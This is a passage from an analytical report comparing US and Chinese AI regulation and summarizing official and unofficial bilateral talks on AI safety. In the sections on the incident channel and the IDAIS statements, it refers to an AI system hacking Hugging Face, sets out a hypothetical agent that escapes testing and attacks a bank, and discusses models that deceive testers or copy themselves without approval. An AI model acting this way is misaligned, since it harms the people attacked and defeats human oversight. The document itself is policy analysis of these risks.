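| Moderate | Some agreement, with important differences | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
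| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The scale has no grade for a complete lack of overlap, so "weak" is the lowest score a topic could get.

Seven of the eight risks had at least moderate overlap, compared with seven of the twelve governance approaches. On this evidence, the two countries agree more about the risks than about how to govern them. Houlihan's work on sport would suggest the opposite, since it describes governments with different aims choosing similar instruments.

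However, the labels are broad enough to hide large differences. Under "dangerous capabilities", both countries' documents mention chemical weapons. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state think tank grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model shouldn't produce. President Biden's 2023 order instead dealt with how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet.

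The category "licensing and registration" also includes rules that apply to different systems. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. China's registry instead covered algorithms that could influence public opinion. A small but popular news app could therefore fall under the Chinese rule but not the American one, and the reverse could be true of a huge model that few people had heard of.

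The study's American material is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and Biden's order, which features heavily in the analysis, was no longer in force when the study came out. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that American policy on standards, chip controls and talks with China has been more continuous than the change of president suggests.

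The study also left out state policies, which now provide most of the binding American rules for frontier developers. New York has since created a register, Illinois has required audits, and California has required hidden marks. All three tools were in the study's moderate category, so an updated study that included the states might show as much overlap as before, even without Biden's order.

### From the 2025 action plans to the 2026 order

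A comparison made at one moment can show that policies are similar, but not that they have become more similar. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* offers better evidence of change. It compares the White House's July 2025 plan with China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same month through the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan is separate from AI Plus and carries less authority than the American one, because the government didn't issue it directly.

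Just Security found that both governments wanted to speed up the use of AI at home, promote exports and open-source models abroad, and manage risks without holding back development. Safety came second to growth in both plans, but the two countries had reached that position from opposite directions. Trump had given safety a lower priority than Biden did, while Chinese officials had slowly begun to write more about frontier risks. The American plan was still much more specific, naming particular dangers and the agencies that would test for them.

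The June 2026 order partly changed this. The 2025 plan had said that the decision to release a model, open or closed, was "fundamentally up to the developer". If Axios' sources are right, that is still true of open models under the framework. For closed models, the decision is still legally the developer's, but this is much less clear in practice, because officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

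The order also created a separate track for testing cyber risks under the security agencies. Under the 2025 plan, CAISI and its parent body were to evaluate these risks along with biological, nuclear and other risks. DeBlanc-Knowles warns that companies may not know which agency to deal with. Federal review of hacking risks has therefore become more serious, without a comparable change for biological weapons.

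The US government still puts growth first, which is why the review period shrank before Trump signed the order. But both governments are now doing more about safety, whereas in 2025 the two countries were becoming more alike partly because the United States was doing less.

### Provinces and states

Local governments may resemble each other more than national ones do. Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu studied 200 official AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, according to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), where Wu works. They compared four leading regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with four less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). They read the documents for goals and strategies, and used text analysis to find which terms recurred or appeared together, such as "government", "university" and "industry".

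Researchers found that the national models differed. The United States relied on markets and voluntary guidance, while China steered companies towards a central plan. Locally, wealth and technical capacity shaped policy more than the political system did. California and Guangdong both worked with universities and technology companies to attract talent and investment. Montana and Qinghai, which lacked a similar industrial base, both wrote modest and fairly general policies.

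This is convergence in how governments develop an AI industry, and it is little evidence that their rules on filing, testing or labelling are alike. The documents also predate California's passage of SB 53. The study still helps explain why similar policies appear, since officials in Guangdong and California could arrive at them independently.

### Words and enforcement

All three comparisons rely on official documents, so they measure what governments said they would do. Sheehan and Singer judged some of China's early rules too vague to enforce, so counting those provisions would have overstated how strict China was.

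Documents can also make a government look less strict than it is. Biden's order contained mandatory reporting and Trump's contains none, so someone comparing only the texts would conclude that federal control had weakened. But the Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that Biden's requirements were small compared with what Trump has built. Axios describes the result as a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies, which leaves few documents to compare.

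China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that Chinese enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI among the CAC's targets. Both governments have become more active, but on different issues. The best-documented Chinese enforcement so far concerns labels on consumer apps, while the best-documented American intervention concerned the hacking ability of a frontier model.

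### How much convergence is there?

The two systems have converged on pre-release review and hidden labels, although on the American side the labels come mostly from one state. Audits and registration are partial matches at best. Saying that the United States has adopted China's system would be an exaggeration, because most of what is filed in China would never reach an American reviewer.

The two systems' purposes have also moved closer, but mainly in what officials say they worry about. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills. Cyber attacks are probably the strongest shared concern, since Chinese officials now write about them and the American review centers on them.

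The tests lag behind these concerns. China's filing standard still doesn't measure hacking ability. The American review has no equivalent of China's questions about politics and history, and the First Amendment would make such questions very hard to defend in court.

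## What have official US–China talks on AI agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. Two years earlier, they had stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed on any rules for AI companies, and it was unclear whether they had met again for the dialogue since September or whether the channel worked.

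### Talks before 2026

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris attended for the United States and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, for China. The two countries signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 others and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that developers had a strong responsibility to test them.

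On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. This was the first international understanding on pre-release review. The United States took part, but China, which already required companies to submit models before launch, did not.

Later that month, President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. Arranging them took six months. On 14 May 2024, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council met Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

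The United States and China agreed on more at the United Nations that year, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution encouraged countries to test AI systems before deployment and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks and labels. Neither resolution was binding.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and probably easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It included no way to verify compliance, but both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later cite the other's account.

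### Beijing and New York

Biden left office two months later. His successor, Trump, discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, on the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The two leaders agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" and chartered a joint board for trade and another for investment. Washington and Beijing also agreed to start an AI dialogue after the summit, but they did not hold one until four months later.

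On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and gives no details.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The Geneva talks were earlier, so the ministry presumably meant the first in a new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

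Diplomats and a security official had led the talks in Geneva, but tariff negotiators led the talks in New York. Xinhua named nobody from the CAC, which runs China's filing system for AI models, or from CAISI or the NSA, which test American models. Technical staff may have attended, but the choice of tariff negotiators to lead suggests that the two governments saw AI as one more subject for their economic talks.

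### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight.

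The two governments describe the same arrangements in slightly different words. The American wording below is from the fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
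| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Trade items | Tariffs, Chinese coal purchases and rare earths | Tariffs, but not coal or rare earths |

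The two governments use different names but probably mean the same thing. Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American channel would be useless if an ordinary AI agent attacked a power station.

The White House announced an agreement on the name, but China didn't repeat the announcement. Xi may have agreed in conversation and seen no need to change official Chinese usage. Either way, an American fact sheet isn't enough to show what Beijing thinks it has promised.

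The dates also differ, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Yonhap took the American wording to refer to the next meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for November in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between the two presidents could count as the next session of the dialogue, even if no technical experts met.

Neither text names anyone to lead the dialogue, sets an agenda or gives a date for any session after November. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

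The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This is separate from the incident channel, although both could presumably be used if an AI system attacked a military network.

### What each side wanted from the dialogue

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. His description of China's position is hard to reconcile with Chinese law, under which companies had filed more than a thousand generative AI services. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control".

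Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported dialogue with China but wrote that it could not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios's limit would still let American officials compare testing methods with China, but they would have trouble agreeing to common rules.

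Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Roytburg observes that the visit let Beijing present itself as the responsible party on AI while it was also asking Washington to loosen chip controls.

Some observers thought the summit produced little. A Manila Times report, republished as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said some experts still valued the working groups, which could keep problems from escalating.

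The critics have a good case on AI, since the two leaders' agreement fits into three sentences. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a possible reason they didn't agree on more in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A short agreement can still be useful if officials fill in the details afterwards, and they had two months to do so before the leaders met again.

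### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control superintelligence.

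The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

None of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The Chinese account included only the broader idea that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had used the same phrase in a speech in Washington two months earlier, so the Chinese account doesn't confirm that he agreed to anything new.

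The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the nuclear statement of 2024, but much weaker. The earlier statement covers one decision, and both governments published it. In the Shenzhen understanding, "military decisions" could mean anything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets, and "involved" is a lower standard than "control". An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target an AI system suggests is involved in the decision, but may have little control over it.

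Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Chinese officials may remember the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Without a written text, Beijing can't tell whether the understanding would rule out such weapons.

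### Is the dialogue meeting?

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. His most likely counterpart is He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York, but neither September text names him to the role.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had established the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not mention a new session. Eight days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may be all that either government meant by the "next exchange". Any separate meeting between officials received little publicity.

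The presidents can agree that guardrails are a good idea, but other people have to do the dialogue's technical work, such as comparing tests or deciding how to describe a dangerous model. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at Brookings, where outside experts were still working on the basics of how to run the dialogue two weeks after the governments announced it.

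### Does the incident channel work?

In the same November speech, Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" the channel. There is no public evidence that they have since finished or used it.

The American proposal covers only incidents that affect national security, and it can be hard to decide which ones do. When an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing, because an American model had attacked an American company. But China had an obvious interest in knowing what had happened. Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and its chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had fought off the attack with an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked the team.

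Suppose instead that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts breaking into a Chinese bank. The bank's staff can see that the attack is coming from American servers, but not whether it is an accident, a crime or an NSA operation. The NSA was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing would learn from a useful warning that the attack was an accident, which systems the agent had reached and whether the company had shut it down.

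American officials could send that warning only if they knew about the escape. State laws give companies between 72 hours and 15 days to report a critical incident, which is far too slow. The White House task force on super intelligence is building a faster system for labs to warn the government, and a channel to Beijing will probably depend on that system.

Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A government that had launched the attack deliberately could use the channel to call it an accident. Technical evidence such as logs from the escaped agent would help, but the logs might reveal how the model broke in. The two governments should settle in advance what a warning would contain, because American officials are unlikely to agree on releasing such logs during an emergency.

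The two governments also need to decide who will answer warnings sent through the channel. The Treasury negotiated it, but would be an odd choice to receive a technical warning at night. Assigning responsibility also doesn't guarantee an answer. During the spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not answer the crisis telephone, even though it was clear who was responsible for the line on each side.

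On 23 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with an alert system. That is probably easier for them, since a government can agree to receive warnings without accepting any limit on its own AI. But they will have to judge each other's warnings before they have any means of verification.

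### Did similar rules bring the governments together?

The bilateral texts don't mention the tools that the two countries share, which they might have done if similar rules had prompted the talks.

| Text | Registration or filing | Testing | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| US resolution at the UN, March 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No | No | No |
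| White House fact sheet on AI, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Chinese text on AI, September 2026 | No | No | No |

Trump's "minimum guardrails" could include testing, but he said he and Xi didn't discuss what the guardrails meant. The two texts that mention shared tools date from 2023 and 2024, before the June 2026 order on pre-release review and China's detailed labelling rules. However, many countries negotiated those texts, which run to several pages, while the leaders' statements on AI are a few sentences long. Officials could also have discussed testing in New York without including it in the summary.

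Fear of what AI can do explains more. Mythos alarmed the White House a month before the Beijing summit. By mid-September, Hugging Face had also been attacked and an Anthropic employee had resigned in protest. Washington then proposed a channel for the kind of incident these events had made easier to imagine.

Trade bargaining seems to explain when and where the talks took place. The same officials negotiated AI and tariffs at the same meeting, and the leaders announced the results together. In Washington they also extended their trade truce by two months. But AI doesn't seem to have been just leverage in the trade talks. The leaders discussed it in Shenzhen even though the US government had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. China may have wanted the AI talks for their own sake, or it may have had too much at stake in the rest of the package to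 cancel.

The timing of the talks is weak evidence that similar rules help. The governments held AI talks in 2024, when Biden's reporting requirement was in force, and again in 2026, after Trump had introduced pre-release review. They apparently held none in 2025, when Washington had dropped the reporting requirement and not yet adopted the review. But there were only two rounds of talks, and alarm about new models could have caused both the regulation and the talks. The sequence in 2026 also counts against the idea, because Trump went to Beijing in May, before he signed the review order on 2 June.

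## What have unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts agreed?

American and Chinese experts have agreed on far more than their governments have. Since 2023, scientists from both countries have jointly called for mandatory registration of powerful models, limits no AI system may cross, and ways for states to check each other's claims. But there is little firm evidence that these agreements have changed policy.

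### Who takes part

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its founders were Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua; Yoshua Bengio, who has also won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. IDAIS also includes experts from outside the United States and China, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of its most prominent signatories, who work in Canada.

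A few people from companies have also signed the statements. IDAIS lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research as signatories in Beijing in 2024, and an Anthropic researcher as a signatory at the next two meetings. No signatory of the first four statements is listed as working for OpenAI or Google.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a smaller dialogue on AI and national security. They held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The dialogue began when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who has also signed at least three IDAIS statements. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, was leading the American team by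 2025.

The Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. Xue Lan, an IDAIS signatory, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Another signatory, Wei Kai, directs the AI institute at a research academy under the industry ministry. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, explains that academics often fill official advisory bodies in China, while company executives dominate the debate in the United States.

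Other exchanges continued in 2025 and 2026. A dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025 and produced a written consensus, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American researchers describe presenting a method for spotting early signs of losing control of an AI system at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. They modeled it on how intelligence agencies watch for coming crises.

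### The five IDAIS statements

| Meeting | Registration | Red lines | Safety assurance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Mandatory above a capability threshold | Governments should define them and be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses one | Developers must satisfy regulators | Independent audits of developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs above a threshold | Five proposed | Developers must show that they won't cross the lines | International audits of national rules |
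| Venice, September 2024 | Part of agreements between states | Keeps the Beijing lines and adds early-warning thresholds | A "safety case" before launch | Research on checking claims by developers and other states |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not among its three main demands | Global and verifiable | Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards | An international body to coordinate it |
| London, April 2026 | No | No, but cyber thresholds should trigger testing | Testing, and a delayed release where needed | Leading countries build their own capacity to test |

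In the first statement, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to make anyone who builds, sells or uses a sufficiently capable model register it. The duty would also cover open-source versions and models that others had adapted from the original. The scientists wanted governments to know which powerful models existed before something went wrong. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

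Five months later, the group proposed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these things. The other limits depend on this last one, because a model that can deceive its testers could pass a safety test it should fail.

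The scientists didn't define how to measure whether a model had crossed any of these limits. For example, they didn't say how large a loss makes a cyberattack "serious". They asked researchers to develop tests before models came close to the limits. When an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face two years later, the American and Chinese governments still had no agreed way to tell whether a model had crossed the limit on cyberattacks.

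The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), gave the most detail on how regulation would work. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system's design is safe. Making a safety case is harder than passing a fixed set of test questions, because the developer also has to explain why the tests are enough. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or launched it. The scientists accepted that national rules would differ, but asked states to make them comparable enough that each state could recognise the others' rules.

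Singapore hosted a separate meeting of more than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese, in April 2025. Several IDAIS regulars, among them Bengio and Russell, helped organise it. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published the following month, sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. It sets research priorities and asks for no new laws, so a scientist could sign it without taking a position on registration or licensing. It also argues that rivals can share some safety research without losing an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do.

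In Shanghai that July, the IDAIS scientists warned about deception by AI systems. They said some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts, and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines".

The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that people with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It says the United States and China in particular have a responsibility to coordinate. It also calls on governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability that triggers testing and a delayed release, and to set that level in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

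Trump's order of 2 June has a similar design but is voluntary. Its framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, for which the scientists had considered delays especially important.

### What became of mandatory registration?

Neither country has enacted what the scientists asked for in 2023. China's filing duty depends on whether the public can use a service, not on how capable the model is. The American threshold is based on capability, but it covers only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. New York's register lists developers rather than models. Biden's reporting requirement came closer in some ways, since it was compulsory and applied only to the largest models. He signed it the same week as the Oxford meeting, and Trump later revoked it.

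The demand to register copies of open-source models is still the furthest from becoming law. It would be very hard to enforce because thousands of people can download and alter a model, and each might then have to register their version with the government.

Combining China's compulsory filing with the American capability threshold would come fairly close to the 2023 proposal. But the scientists agreed on that proposal when the two countries' rules were much less similar than they are now, so they did not need similar national rules to agree.

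### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams worked on the more basic problem that they meant different things by the same words. They decided to set out each side's definitions for readers to compare, rather than negotiate shared ones. Each side drew on documents from its government.

The first six terms the American and Chinese experts discussed were mostly military, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings (2024) published the first glossary in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The teams had proposed 20 terms about AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 but defined only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). This pace is slow for a technology that changes every few months, though the five official nuclear powers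 spent about ten years on their own glossary.

Participants described their other methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell whose weapon it was. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. This let them discuss how a mistake might escalate without first arguing about who was to blame.

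Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these memos among its most useful products. A government that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers of AI has a reason to neglect safety too. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the dangers, and published safety rules might provide some of the same reassurance if the other side believes that companies follow them.

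By April 2024 the American and Chinese teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

### Did any of this reach an official text?

Seven months after Brookings reported that view on nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Kahl said in January 2025 that participants were "proud" the presidents had endorsed it.

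The timing fits, but the idea wasn't new to the American government. In 2022, when Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief, its Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle may therefore have passed from the American government into the dialogue. The dialogue could still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the principle. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of the order of events and participants' accounts.

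Chinese leaders seem to borrow language from experts. In 2021 the committee that Xue chaired wrote that AI should always be under human control. As Sheehan points out, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 echoed the phrase, and Xi was still using it in Washington in September 2026. But the committee was a domestic body and wrote those words two years before IDAIS first met.

IDAIS may have strengthened the case for AI safety in Beijing. Its scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in March 2024, and the organisers say the officials responded enthusiastically. Four months later, a major Communist Party meeting called for a system to oversee AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the scientists met officials again after the Shanghai dialogue and that Hinton met some of them privately. Concordia's founder signed the Shanghai statement,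 so its account isn't independent.

In July 2026, Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not have meant the same thing by this as safety researchers do. Chinese scientists had also been making the argument at home for years, so his remarks are hard to attribute to the international meetings in particular. For the first four dialogues, the organisers report no equivalent meeting specifically with American officials.

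The London statement resembles later American policy more closely. The scientists wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists, and according to Concordia AI, Bessent described the official dialogue as an effort to stop powerful models spreading to "non-state actors". But there is no public evidence that American officials used the London text. Anthropic announced Mythos in the same month as the London meeting, and alarm about that model is enough to explain why scientists and officials shared this worry.

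An article in China-US Focus makes a broader claim, that Track II laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. The first official meeting, held in Geneva in 2024 after nearly five years of unofficial talks, is poor evidence for this. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

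### Objections

A joint statement is weak evidence of what American and Chinese scientists think in general, because organisers invite people who already think the risks deserve discussion, and anyone who dislikes the final text can decline to sign. A criticism in another China-US Focus article is that most participants in AI dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, with few from industry or technical research. This criticism applies more to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue than to IDAIS.

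The participants' best reply is that they also record disagreements. The glossary lists differing definitions side by side, and Schneider says the war games showed where the teams misread each other. Hass noticed that the Chinese team was more sceptical that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking, would arrive soon or at all. This difference could matter in a negotiation, because someone who doubts that such AI is coming has less reason to accept burdensome limits on developing it.

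Chinese participants may also be passing on official messages. On 24 September 2026, the day before the White House announced the incident channel, two CISS fellows called for something very similar in the state newspaper China Daily. Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to clarify which incidents require notification, and Zhou Bo suggested clear conditions for making contact in an AI crisis (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the two were giving independent advice or preparing readers for a deal that was nearly done.

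Chinese experts' closeness to their government can be useful. When a Chinese expert with ministry ties signs a statement, Beijing probably has no strong objection to it, whereas an American professor's signature is almost no evidence of Washington's views. But R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings dialogue, notes that governments keep "total deniability" over what unofficial (Track II) dialogues produce. Even a message directly from Beijing would not commit it to anything. Kyle Chan of Brookings wants official talks for this reason, and says in China Daily that a "green light from the top" matters in China.

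Results are also hard to measure. Xiao Qian of CISS, who has taken part since 2019, said in 2025 that the teams had achieved their original aims of communication and mutual understanding, though political tension had limited their progress. Outsiders cannot check this, and there would be no evidence of a misunderstanding that the dialogue prevented.

Edelman makes a more modest case for Track II. He argues that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so outsiders can work through ideas that governments are then free to use or ignore. The glossary and the Venice statement are good examples of such work, but they don't show whether officials used any of it. The drafters of the Lima statement could settle the most important case by explaining where its wording came from.

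## How could similar rules make cooperation easier?

Similar rules could make cooperation easier by giving American and Chinese officials common terms for risks and tests, and by creating agencies in each country whose staff do the same job. They could also weaken the argument that neither country can risk restraining its companies, and let each government learn from the other's experience. None of this requires a treaty, and the most developed case for cooperation is designed not to rely on one.

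### Three proposals from July 2026

Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposes an approach that requires very little of the two governments. Sheehan thinks they probably can't agree on meaningful binding limits for now. He wants each country to reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does.

Talks would still let American and Chinese experts exchange ways of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. If the details of a test could show someone how to cause harm, the experts could discuss their general approach instead. Talks would also show each government what precautions the other was taking. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win.

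Sheehan wants officials to gain confidence in how well the other side understands the technology, but his approach doesn't rely on trusting its intentions. He also rules out trading safety measures for chips, because a government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. He concedes that the approach may not be enough.

Self-interest is least likely to be enough for precautions that put a country at a disadvantage if it takes them alone. It gives a country good enough reason to test whether a model could attack its power grid, but much less reason to delay a model for six months while a rival catches up.

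In their Brookings proposal, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander adopt Sheehan's approach and suggest a short agenda. Technical experts from both governments would start with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards. Chip controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The experts could discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but MacCarthy and Schonander say American officials shouldn't press China to restrict those models.

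MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of these weapons.

On the same day, MacCarthy (2026) published a more ambitious plan, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, which proposes reviewing all models before release for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks. A neutral body would write the standards, and authorised auditors would certify models that met them. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could host a Chinese open-weight model only if it had passed. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

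MacCarthy thinks the alternative is for each country to ban the other's models. That would be expensive for American companies. An analyst MacCarthy cites says Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

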